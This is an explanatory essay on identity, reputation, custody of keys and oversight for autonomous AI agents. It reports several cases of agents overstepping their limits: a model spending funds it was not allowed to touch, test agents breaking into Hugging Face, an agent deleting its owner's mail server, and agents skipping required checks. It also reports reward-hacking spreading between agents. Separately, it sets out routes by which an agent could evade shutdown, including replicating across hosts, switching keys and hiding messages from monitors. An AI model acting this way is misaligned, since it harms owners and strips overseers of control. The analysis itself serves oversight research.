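A median is safer than an average, because an attacker has to supply about half of the reviews to control it. But rated agents on Base have about four reviews each, so five false ones would be enough and would cost less than two cents in total. The researchers therefore also want to limit the influence of each funder or verified identity, not just each wallet. An attacker could respond by funding every wallet from a different source, which would take more effort but wouldn't be very difficult.

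They also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit and lose it if their review turns out to be false. In the *ERC-8004* thread, someone replying to an earlier proposal for deposits pointed out that deposits provide little security unless somebody can settle disputes. Deciding whether a customer's complaint about a translation is honest requires a judge, and the standard doesn't provide one.

### The register that hasn't launched

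The validation register was supposed to help where reviews aren't enough. An agent's owner or manager would name a validator and post a fingerprint of the work, and the validator would respond with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job, with a deposit it would forfeit if it lied about the result, or it might check a certificate from protected hardware or a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output.

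In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed this register only on test networks, and Xiong and colleagues found no live version by mid-May. Singh reported in September that the developers had withdrawn it to rework it with specialists in protected hardware, and that it was still not an official register. A post in the *ERC-8004* thread also mentions people working on revisions. Teams that need validation now have to arrange it with a particular provider.

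In the *ERC-8004* thread, an AI developer worried that an agent's identity doesn't include the model behind it. The designers replied that validation could check the model where it matters, and that reputation would be enough otherwise. That answer is weaker without working validation, because for now customers mostly have to rely on reputation.

Even a working validation register would leave the translation agent's customers with two problems. Repeating a translation usually produces different words, so a mismatch doesn't show that the original was bad. The agent's side also chooses the validator, and a dishonest owner could choose a friend or another of their own wallets. Customers would therefore have to know and trust the validator, just as they would a reviewer.

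### Limiting the loss instead

AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money honest customers can lose to false reviewers, but doesn't try to identify those reviewers. Agents extend trust to one another in fixed amounts of money, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller.

Suppose a customer trusts a translation agency for $50, and the agency trusts the translation agent for $30. The customer has never dealt with the agent but can pay it up to $30 through this connection. If the job costs $20, a program on the blockchain sends the money and sets aside $20 of trust on each link so that nobody can use it for another payment. If the customer is satisfied or has no strong opinion, the program releases the trust. If the customer complains, the program permanently removes that $20 of trust.

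Suppose a fraudster runs a group of false sellers, and honest agents have only two links into the group, each worth $10. The fraudster can create 10,000 more sellers and have them trust one another for millions, but every payment from an honest customer must still cross one of those two links, so honest customers can lose at most $20 in total. Under ERC-8004's averages, by contrast, each new false identity gives the fraudster another vote.

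The same rules allow a different attack, in which a malicious buyer pays honest sellers and then complains every time, using up trust that honest agents need. To limit this, AgentValve lets a buyer build links to honest sellers only by paying them and leaving good feedback, and it caps the number of links a payment can cross. The attack is still possible, but if the cap is four, each dollar the attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents.

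Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026 and artificial payments. Customers' possible losses stayed within the limit when the researchers added as many as 10,000 false identities. This confirms that the program follows its rules, but the test couldn't show whether real customers would set sensible limits on their trust. A fraudster could still earn a good deal of trust through months of honest work and then cheat everyone at once.

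Trust in AgentValve starts with a set of "TrustRoots", which receive the first links when the system launches and are assumed to be honest. A new seller pays one of them a fee for its first incoming link. Somebody has to choose these roots, and if a fraudster controls one, the guarantee fails.

Each ordinary payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 to approve. That is reasonable for a $20 translation, but at least forty times the price of a service that charges a tenth of a cent.

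## Can an agent hold an identity that no human controls?

A customer who finds the translation agent in a blockchain register can't tell whether a person also has the agent's secret key. Protected hardware, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), can provide fairly good evidence that no person has the key, but much weaker evidence that nobody controls the agent. The people who write its code, run its machine and supply its model can still influence what it signs or stop it from signing.

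### Creating a key that nobody has seen

The administrator of an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory, including secret keys. A processor with protected hardware isolates part of the memory from the operating system and the administrator, so that only the program running there can read it.

Suppose the translation agent's owner wants to give it a key that nobody can reach. The owner loads the agent's program onto a rented server with such a processor. As the program starts, the hardware computes the program's fingerprint, a short code that would differ if anyone had altered the program. The program then generates a key pair inside the isolated memory, publishes the public key, and never sends out the secret key.

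To convince customers of this, the owner uses remote attestation, in which the hardware issues a signed certificate about the program it is running. Nous Research, whose agent TEE_HEE ran on Intel hardware, lists the certificate's four main parts:

- the fingerprint of the software and its settings
- a field that the program fills in, for example with its public key
- the hardware's configuration, which shows whether its built-in software is a version known to be secure
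- a chain of signatures leading back to Intel's own public key

A customer checks the signatures, builds the program from its published source code and compares the fingerprints. If they match, the customer knows that this exact program ran on genuine Intel hardware and reported this public key. The certificate doesn't directly show that the secret key stayed inside, so the customer also has to read the code, or rely on someone who has, to confirm that nothing in it would reveal the key.

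An account on a website is harder to put beyond human control than a key, because its password exists before the hardware receives it. Besides changing TEE_HEE's passwords, the program checked that the email account behind its X account had no recovery options, and removed the X account's phone number, connected apps and open sessions. It then immediately obtained a certificate containing the account's name. X could still suspend the account. The developers pointed out that a key is simpler, since an agent could sign every post with it and followers could ignore posts without a valid signature.

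But a sealed key is easy to lose. Phala, a company that runs protected servers for AI agents, warns that keys held only in protected memory disappear when the hardware fails or restarts. The translation agent would then lose its wallet and, if it used a did:key identifier, its identity. A backup would prevent this but give an attacker a second place to look for the key. Phala proposes using a network of computers to protect the backup, so customers would have to trust the network's operators not to collude.

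### Whom do customers still have to trust?

Customers have to trust the chip maker, because an attacker who found a flaw in the chip might extract the key and produce valid signatures. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says that this approach protects a key only while the hardware remains uncompromised. Customers also depend on the company that hosts the machine, which can switch it off even though it can't read the key.

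The author of the code may have more power than either company. Most software needs updates, and a new version could reveal the key. Customers who checked the certificate again would see a new fingerprint, but the new version might already have revealed the key by then. If one person can approve an update alone, that person effectively controls the agent's identity, even without having seen its secret key.

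The outside service that ran TEE_HEE's language model couldn't have stolen the key, but it could have controlled what the agent posted by changing the model's answers. Some graphics processors now offer similar protection, so an operator can run the model inside protected hardware too, but this requires a model whose weights are available to download.

A person can also steer an agent through inputs such as email or social media, without changing its code. In *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with agents on the open internet, the agents' main difficulty in trusting one another was telling an autonomous agent from a person who prompts a model and passes off its output as an agent's. Attestation helps if the program has no private channel for its operator's instructions, but it can't show who wrote the messages that arrive through public channels.

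Phala advertises that its servers keep an agent's code and memory "sealed from everyone, including the cloud provider or its creator", which reasonably describes what the hardware is designed to do. Phala also calls such agents "self-sovereign", but that is harder to justify while people choose the code, control the updates and own the machines.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a small agent designed to reduce this dependence on hardware and operators. The agent's weights are calculated directly from its secret key, and a blockchain program stores a fingerprint of them. At every step, the agent must prove mathematically that its weights still match the fingerprint, without revealing the key. The blockchain accepted every step during a 2.36-day run on a test network, and in a separate test it rejected a substitute set of weights.

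This ties a key to the model that acts under it, but the model has only 416 weights, and they are effectively random. A language model gets its weights from training, so nobody could calculate the translation agent's weights from its key. Suzuki acknowledges that whoever runs the machine could still halt or seize the agent.

### Who held Truth Terminal's keys?

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous on X in 2024, is the best-known supposed example of an agent with its own money. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, made it by further training an openly available Llama model on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the chatbot about $50,000 in bitcoin. That autumn, its posts inspired a token called GOAT,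 whose total market value later peaked at about $1 billion.

Accounts differ on who created the token. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that Truth Terminal issued it, but their paper with Liu attributes it to fans, and the Collective Intelligence Project says it was created in response to the chatbot's posts. Truth Terminal probably did not issue the token itself.

The claim that Truth Terminal managed its own wallet is also doubtful. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey posted that he managed the wallet, and the chatbot could neither create tokens nor trade. In October 2024 the Daily Dot found that the wallet held nearly half a million dollars, with money coming from token traders' donations, but it was unclear whether the chatbot had ever used it. Ayrey later considered putting the assets into a charitable trust with a board of human trustees, which suggests that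 he could move them.

Truth Terminal's writing attracted a great deal of money, but the available evidence suggests that a person had the key throughout, so the case doesn't show that a model can hold or manage money.

### What happened in Spore.fun?

The agents in Spore.fun, an experiment that Marvin Tong and the team at Phala launched in December 2024, had a better claim to their own keys. Protected hardware held each agent's wallet key and X password. Each agent issued a token on the Solana blockchain and was supposed to pay for its server from the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create successors with slightly different settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to shut down.

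Phala says that these agents "evolve without human intervention". Hu and Rong followed the project for four months, examined the original agent's blockchain transactions and 17,214 of its posts, and held two interviews with core developers. The basic cycle worked, with agents opening accounts, issuing tokens and producing 13 successors over four further generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

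People intervened repeatedly. Traders, some using automated programs, bought up tokens at launch and left the new agents with little money. The developers rewrote the launch procedure, found that the new version annoyed legitimate buyers, and rewrote it again. They also kept a kill switch that could end any agent.

Even the most striking sign of independence involved a developer. Two agents, Adam and Eve, began with identical code. When a developer suggested letting the public help design their successors, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in them, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then turned the difference into separate rules for the two families. Hu and Rong attribute the posts to the agents' different memories, not to any intention of their own. People on social media could also influence those memories, and some got an agent to repeat an insult by repeating it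 many times themselves.

X also had power over the agents. It limits each account to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools. It can also suspend accounts it considers manipulative, regardless of what hardware stores their passwords.

| | Truth Terminal | TEE_HEE | Spore.fun agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet key | Its creator | Protected hardware | Protected hardware |
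| Access to the X account | Its creator | Protected hardware, then also the developers after seven days | Protected hardware |
| Who could stop the agent | Its creator | The developers, by unplugging the machine | The developers, with a kill switch |

Spore.fun is good evidence that agents can run for months with keys in protected hardware, but weaker evidence that they can support themselves. Hu and Rong say that the self-funding worked as designed, but they don't give the agents' running costs. The money came from people speculating on tokens and depended more on public excitement than on anything useful the agents did.

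### Can a language model look after its own keys?

A language model calls another program to sign something, and that program uses the key. Good software can keep the key hidden from the model as well as from people, so that nobody can trick the model into revealing it. But the model can still request the wrong signature. For example, someone who tricks the translation agent into paying a false invoice gets the agent's money without needing its key.

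A model may also use a key it isn't authorized to use. OpenAI disclosed that, to finish a task, one of its internal research models had spent another party's test funds without permission (Ishtiaque, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract*).

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues built a prototype for exchanging credentials in which a model followed written instructions and ordinary programs handled the cryptography. They tested how reliably models could manage the security steps.

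The researchers ran three tests with OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. In two of them, agents from the same organisation checked each other's credentials, and then one issued the other a new credential. One of these tests used the LangChain software framework and the other used AutoGen, and the researchers ran each 100 times per model. In the third test, which they ran ten times per model, agents from different organisations checked each other.

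GPT-4.1 almost always succeeded with AutoGen and in the test between organisations, but it often failed with LangChain, although its instructions were nearly the same. One cause was how the software gave the model access to its tools. Agents also forgot data they had already received, waited for a message that never came, or lost track of which step they had reached.

The model sometimes altered a credential while passing it along, by leaving out a required field or misspelling one. This was inconvenient but fairly safe, because an altered credential fails the signature check. Some agents then asked the other side to try again without being told to.

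One run went wrong more seriously. An agent failed to prove its identity, and both agents agreed that checking only the other one was enough. They then issued the credential, against their written instructions. The cryptography couldn't prevent this, because the agents had skipped the check that used it.

That was the only security-critical failure in several hundred runs, but nobody was trying to cause one. A dishonest agent could suggest the same shortcut to every agent it met until one accepted. The models tested are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer spelling mistakes, but the experiment can't show whether they would refuse the shortcut.

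Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues now plan to have fixed code pass the credentials along, leaving the model only the decisions that need judgement. The same division would suit a wallet, with fixed code enforcing the spending limits. But someone has to choose those limits, and if the code can't be changed, nobody can correct a limit that turns out to be wrong.

### Four levels of self-sovereignty

Some researchers expect an independent agent to do more than keep a key from people. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acts online without ongoing human participation, and obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running. It must also be able to survive the loss of a particular machine and adapt when conditions change.

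They describe four levels on the way there:

| Level | What the agent can do | What still holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks | A sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and money, and can withdraw them |
| 2 | Control its own funds and cover its costs | It depends on a particular host, which can stop it however much money it has |
| 3 | Continue after losing any one machine | It can't reliably adapt when markets or platform rules change |
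| 4 | Change its own methods and code to keep working | No single company or person can easily direct or stop it |

These levels measure how independently an agent runs, not whether it has exclusive control of its key. TEE_HEE had a sealed key but was at level 1 because its developers supplied the machine. Conversely, an agent could pay all its own bills while its developer kept a copy of the key. Qu and colleagues expect early developers to prefer arrangements that give them a share of an agent's earnings, including a shared wallet from which the developer can withdraw money.

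Truth Terminal also belongs at level 1 if Ayrey controlled its wallet. The Spore.fun agents came closer to level 2 while their tokens sold well. They produced successors, but these ran on Phala's servers and the developers could stop any of them, so the experiment didn't reach level 3.

In Qu and colleagues' model, even a level 4 agent pursues a goal that its developer chose. It can change how it tries to earn money but cannot decide to stop trying. They assume this to keep the analysis manageable, and say that agents that rewrote their own goals would raise different and poorly understood problems.

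### Can an agent earn its keep?

To reach level 2, an agent must expect to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues write this break-even condition as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a day. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computing and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating work that failed.

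Suppose the translation agent takes 20 jobs a day at $3 each, and customers accept and pay for 90% of them. Its expected revenue is 20 × 0.9 × $3 = $54. If it spends $30 on the model, $4 on tools, $6 on its server, $2 on transaction fees and $6 on repeated work, its costs are $48 and it keeps $6. If customers accept only 75% of the translations, revenue falls to $45 and the agent loses $3 a day, even if its costs stay the same. At those costs, it needs an acceptance rate of 80% to break even.

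*Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that an agent on a blockchain freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction, but that anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later.

There is little evidence that agents meet the condition through ordinary work. Qu and colleagues cite one that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post, but they don't give its costs. They also mention a model that its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, a week of continuous use would cost $168, leaving $32 of the $200 for everything else.

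The *OpenLife* agents found that ways of earning money were blocked, and some readers dismissed their mass posting as "slop". *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, places agents that sustain themselves on blockchain revenue among the areas with the least existing work.

Qu and colleagues nevertheless consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. They concede that agents still struggled with long, realistic jobs, citing a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index. This benchmark gives agents real freelance projects, such as 3D animation and architectural design, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's.

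That figure dates from 2025 and probably understates what newer agents can do, since Qu and colleagues say that models are advancing rapidly. If an agent takes on projects that pay $200 each, and clients pay only for work that meets the benchmark's standard, a 2.5% success rate gives it an expected revenue of $5 per project, which leaves almost nothing for costs. At a hypothetical 40%, the expected revenue would be $80.

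The index measures the quality of work, not profit. It doesn't subtract the cost of running the model, and agents are given their projects, whereas a real freelancer has to find and keep clients. An agent that disappointed more than half of its clients would soon have trouble getting hired. But Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, which becomes more plausible as success rates rise.

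Better models would do less to make an agent independent of people. An agent that earned its income using one of Anthropic's Claude models could pay all its bills and keep its key in sealed hardware, but still lose that income if Anthropic closed its account. It could switch to a model with downloadable weights, but it would then have to cover its costs with work of whatever quality that model could produce.

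## What can people still see and stop?

Suppose the translation agent has been selling copies of its customers' confidential contracts to other agents. To end this, an investigator would have to notice the agent, read what it sends, link its acts to one identity, and stop it. An agent-held identity helps most with linking, because everything the agent signs points to the same key, and least with stopping, because the program can run without the key.

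### Noticing the agent

An agent that works through an employee's chat account looks like the employee. An agent listed in a public register is easier to notice, and anyone can download the entire list from one such register, ERC-8004, as Xiong and colleagues did. But an agent doesn't have to register. It can generate a key, give its address only to its partners, and not appear on any list.

Some networks also keep their lists of agents private. In Teodor's design for Pilot Protocol, the register rejects requests to list the agents on its main network. This protects agents from hostile strangers, but an outside investigator has to ask the company for the list.

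Services can sometimes recognise agents by what they do. *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* (Tom's Hardware) reports that banks detected agents getting into customers' accounts and trying to make payments, against the banks' policies. Banks could recognise agents more easily if every agent signed in with its own identity. But an agent that expects to be refused has a better chance of getting in with the customer's password.

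### What encryption hides

If two agents talk through Slack, the company that runs Slack can read their messages. Agents on Pilot encrypt their messages and usually send them directly, so no company in the middle has a readable copy. Outsiders can still collect metadata, which is information about a message other than its content.

An internet provider that carries the traffic can see both machines' internet addresses, the sender's Pilot number, and the time and size of each packet. The sender's number has to stay readable because the receiving machine uses it to find the right decryption key. Encryption does little to disguise the size, because Pilot adds 70 bytes to each encrypted packet and an observer can subtract them to work out how much the agents sent. Calin also lists the port, a number that indicates the type of service, as visible, but Teodor's packet format encrypts it.

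Say a law firm's agent sends the translation agent 60 kilobytes at 10:00 and gets about the same amount back at 10:04. At 10:05, the translation agent sends 60 kilobytes to an agent it has never contacted. That could be the stolen contract or a draft going to a proofreader. The investigator would know whom to question, but not whether they had done anything wrong.

Metadata reveals more when someone collects it for many agents. Calin mapped Pilot's trust links without reading any messages, and acknowledged that such data can be sensitive. For example, if a law firm's agent suddenly contacts a specialist in Korean merger contracts, the contact may give away a client's plans.

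The company behind Pilot keeps a register that logs when agents join, trust each other or change their keys, and it can export this log to outside security systems. But once two agents connect directly, their traffic bypasses the company's servers. The company then knows that they trust each other, but not how many messages they have exchanged. It can measure their traffic only if its relay is carrying it.

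Encryption protects messages only while they travel between machines. Software at each end has to decrypt the text before the model can process it, and the agent's owner can log it there. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider also receives the decrypted text. An investigator can therefore ask the owner or the provider for the messages, even if the agent has its own key. Neither can help if the agent runs a downloaded model inside protected hardware that no owner can open, so its conversations might then be out of reach.

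People may be able to read agents' messages and still miss a plan. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that adding a monitor during training may teach agents to misbehave more subtly if the misbehaviour still earns a reward. They might learn to coordinate through hidden codes in messages that look ordinary.

### Payments that everyone can see

If the agent's customers pay through a public blockchain, the investigator can see far more. Anyone can look up each payment's sender, receiver, amount and time, and nobody can delete the record. Xiong and colleagues used such records to trace supposedly independent reviewers to a common source of money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) proposes extending existing fraud-detection systems, such as those of the company Chainalysis, to look for harmful behaviour by agents.

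The ledger shows that an account paid the translation agent $20, but not whether the payment was for a translation or a stolen contract. Permanent records can also do harm. If the agent published the stolen contract on a blockchain, the law firm could never get it removed and could only ask websites not to display it. Honest customers lose some privacy too, because a competitor who knows which account is theirs can see how much they spend on translation.

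A lasting key lets investigators link an agent's actions for as long as the agent keeps using it. They can match a signed message from one service with a payment on another, even if the two services have nothing else in common. The AI policy blog Hyperdimensional proposes that each agent keep one unique identifier, much as Americans keep a Social Security number for life. Businesses could then blacklist agents that commit crimes, and the agents' assets could be frozen.

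An agent can get around this by using a second key. The translation agent could use one key for translations and another for selling contracts, and nothing in the keys would show that they belonged to the same agent. The investigator would have to hope the agent made a mistake, such as transferring money from one wallet to the other.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The investigator may also need to look at the agents around the translation agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They were told not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish the task honestly. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated anyway.

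Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one agent was planted to cheat and another 64 were planted to always submit honest work. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

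Open agent networks may behave quite differently from these controlled experiments, because most agents in an open network do different jobs and don't see each other's work by default. The experimental networks also used only one OpenAI model. In Vaid's smaller experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, even when it could see a teammate's successful cheat. The task mattered too, because only the planted cheaters broke the rule on the second problem.

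Something other than copying could also explain the cheating. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although nobody had shown them a cheat. But another experiment varied only the number of cheats agents could see, and a single cheat marked as accepted raised cheating from 44% to 96%. That is strong evidence that seeing what other agents do can change an agent's behavior.

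If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, records of who contacts whom would be valuable even without the messages, because an investigator who caught one agent cheating would know which others to check next. But removing the cheater might come too late to stop others from cheating. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat.

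Cutting agents off from each other could also backfire. In the networks where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% where they stayed silent. An investigator with only metadata couldn't tell whether an agent was spreading the cheat or the warning.

### Should agents be able to talk privately?

Much of what agents send each other should be private. The law firm's contract contains trade secrets, and another customer may want a medical letter translated. Encryption also stops attackers from stealing passwords or altering instructions on the way. If a network's operator kept a master key to check every message, anyone who stole it could read them all. Hyperdimensional argues that agents should be traceable, but that people should still be able to speak anonymously online. It would not extend that anonymity to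 things like renting large amounts of computing power.

The best argument for monitoring is that a group of agents can do harm that nobody would notice by watching them one at a time. Anderson gives the example of a hacking group that used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which it then gave to separate agents. Anthropic, which later exposed the campaign, could at least see all the pieces, because every agent used its model. If the agents had used different companies' models and private channels, perhaps nobody could have seen them all.

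For most agents, I would not expect a general power to read messages to add enough to justify the loss of privacy.

Investigators can use metadata to find a suspicious group of agents, then ask the owners or model providers for the messages. If an agent has no owner and is sealed in protected hardware, there may be nobody to ask. The ability to cut it off then matters more, because people can do that without reading its messages.

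### Who can stop it?

Several organisations could act against the translation agent, but most of them can take away only one of the things it uses.

| Who | What they can do | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Register operator | Delete the agent's entry | The program, its key and its wallet |
| Relay operator | Refuse to carry its traffic | Direct connections |
| Hosting company | Switch off its machine | Copies on other companies' machines |
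| Model provider | Close its account | The agent, if it can switch models |
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze its tokens | Payments in other currencies |
| Websites that list agents | Remove its page | Trade with anyone who has its identifier |

On Pilot, one company runs both the register and the relay. The administrator of a private network there can expel a member, and any agent can withdraw its trust from another, which is supposed to end their communication at once. Teodor describes these powers but gives no example of anyone using them. An agent removed from Pilot could still use the ordinary internet.

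The hosting company has the most direct power to stop an agent, because a program can't run without a machine. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't find out for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But once OpenAI noticed, it could begin shutting down the test runs and quarantine the model's weights, because the agents were running on its computers (OpenAI, 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*).

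A blockchain identity doesn't remove this dependence. Suzuki's small agent, which proved its identity on a blockchain at every step, had to be restarted twice on its host machine in less than two and a half days.

An agent could protect itself by running copies with several hosting companies. Qu and colleagues say that this becomes practical when:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which the agent gets new copies running, and the right side is the rate at which other people shut copies down. Suppose 100 copies are running and each starts another every 20 days on average, which adds five copies a day. If hosting companies take 50 days on average to find and stop a copy, they remove two a day and the number of copies grows. If they take 10 days, they remove ten a day and the number shrinks.

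This comparison treats each shutdown as a separate event, but copies often have something in common. If they all spend from one wallet, freezing the tokens in it could leave every copy unable to pay for its server. If they all sign with the same key, hosting companies can recognise them more easily. Separate wallets and keys would avoid both problems, but each copy would then have to earn enough to pay for its own server.

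A model provider can stop an agent that relies on its servers. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* reports that two members of the US Congress have introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require AI companies to be able to shut down or slow their models. The bill would do little about models people have already downloaded, because the company that made them can't control them on someone else's computer.

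People can also sometimes cut off an agent's money. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a crypto wallet through the blockchain's own rules. But a stablecoin's issuer can freeze the tokens inside the wallet, as the two main issuers do to comply with sanctions. An agent could avoid this by holding a currency with no issuer, such as bitcoin, if its hosting company and model provider would accept it.

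*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, predicts that when people can't stop an agent directly, they will increasingly rely on websites to delist it and issuers to freeze its money. The paper compares these measures to quarantine. It gives no examples of websites delisting an agent.

A program that runs on the blockchain itself is even harder to stop. In 2016, halting one called The DAO took a disputed "hard fork", in which the computers that maintained Ethereum had to adopt new rules. Few agents would justify that much disruption. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* therefore recommends kill switches for smart contracts. Developers would have to build these in before anything went wrong.

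### Why cancelling an identity isn't enough

Suppose the investigator persuades the register's operator to cancel the translation agent's identity. The agent keeps running, because its server doesn't check the register before running programs. It can still sign messages and spend its money. Cancelling the identity has an effect only if other people check the register and stop accepting that identity.

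People may have to check several systems. *NostrAgent* (2026), a proposed identity system, notes that when separate systems handle identity, trust and payment, a cancellation in one doesn't carry over to the others. The translation agent could lose its register entry while its good reviews stay up and its wallet keeps accepting payments. *NostrAgent* would combine all three under one identity that the agent's operator controls. This should help an honest operator whose key has leaked, but a dishonest operator would have no reason to cancel anything.

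*NostrAgent* is also meant to let agents make decisions without contacting a server each time. That makes them faster and more reliable, but an agent that checks a signature offline won't learn that somebody cancelled the identity behind it an hour ago. Permissions that expire quickly would shorten the time a cancelled identity keeps working. Somebody would have to keep renewing them, and could end an agent's access by not doing so.

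A cancelled agent can also come back under a free new key, though it would lose its reviews and any customers who knew it only by its old identifier. That penalty is serious for an agent that has spent years building a reputation but trivial for one set up last week to cheat its first ten customers.

Hyperdimensional suggests tying identifiers to the model an agent runs on, so that an agent couldn't escape a penalty by getting a new key. If enough ownerless agents using a particular model committed crimes, businesses could blacklist every ownerless agent that used it. But this would also punish honest agents using that model, and businesses would often have no way to check whether an agent was lying about which model it used.

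## Who answers for an agent without an owner?

The law firm whose contract the translation agent sold will probably want compensation as well as an end to the sales. It can't sue the agent. Qu and colleagues point out that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and usually hold its developers, deployers or operators liable. In 2025, for instance, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability case brought against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The firm has to find a person or company that is responsible for the agent and can afford to pay.

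### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Several US states have passed laws to keep AI from becoming a legal person. The first was Idaho's, from July 2022, which also covers animals and inanimate objects, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed such a bill in April, but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

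Some sponsors of bills to deny AI personhood worry about people marrying chatbots. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes an Oklahoma representative who said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". Legislators also want to stop companies from blaming their software. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky representative announced a bill in September 2026 that would prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

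Ohio's more detailed bill would bar an AI system from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability, and would make the system's users liable instead (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). That is a reasonable rule when a company blames its AI, but it is less helpful when there is no company. The nearest thing to a user of an ownerless translation agent may be a customer, such as the law firm. If the agent can't own property, somebody also has to decide who owns the money in its wallet.

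Denying personhood to AI may not stop an agent from acting through a company, which is already a legal person. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes how someone might try this in the United States. A person could set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that commits it to do whatever a program decides, and then leave. A corporation wouldn't work because its directors must be human. Under a model law for limited liability companies, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, though Fagan reads the law as letting the founding agreement override this. New York allows 180 days or whatever period the agreement sets. It is uncertain whether a company with no members could lawfully continue for years.

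### When everyone knows the owner

Finding an agent's owner may not settle who is to blame. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with the OpenClaw software. Each had a designated owner, its own virtual machine, and access to email and the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

In one case, a researcher who wasn't the owner asked an agent called Ash to protect a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it deleted its owner's entire mail server, without the owner's knowledge, and reported that the secret was gone. The data was in fact still recoverable. Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for the blame:

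- the researcher who made the request
- the agent that carried it out
- the owner, who hadn't restricted the agent's access
- the developers of OpenClaw, who gave it unrestricted control of the machine
- the company that trained a model which gave way to this sort of pressure

Blame is harder to trace when agents influence each other. In one case, a stranger planted a set of rules in an agent's memory, in a file the stranger could keep editing, and the agent shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the stranger had later added a rule that led the second agent to do harm, that agent's owner might never have heard of the stranger.

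The experiment doesn't show how often such disputes will arise, because the researchers were looking for failures and people prompted most of what the agents did. Cases with several people to blame are also familiar, and courts can divide responsibility among them. Ash's owner could at least have explained what permissions the agent had and handed over its logs. When an agent has no owner, the victim loses a possible defendant and probably the best witness.

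Developers may be poor substitutes for an owner. Shapira and colleagues describe two ways that legal scholars would hold developers liable. A victim could claim that the product's design was defective, or ask a court to take away the developer's unjust profits. Either might work against a company that sells an agent as a service. But Ash ran on open-source software and a model that anyone can download. If an agent like that kept its own earnings, the developers would have no profits from it to give up, and they could reasonably say they didn't know it existed.

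### How an agent loses its owner

An owner can lose control of an agent. Fagan compares this to losing a pet that has no tag, and gives the example of an employee who leaves a firm while one of their programs is still running on its server, and nobody there knows where the program came from.

An agent may also refuse an owner who wants it back. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their real owner, and said that a thief had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. The story was false, and both agents rejected it. But they checked it by messaging the Discord account that the thief supposedly controlled, so if the story had been true, they would have kept following the thief's instructions.

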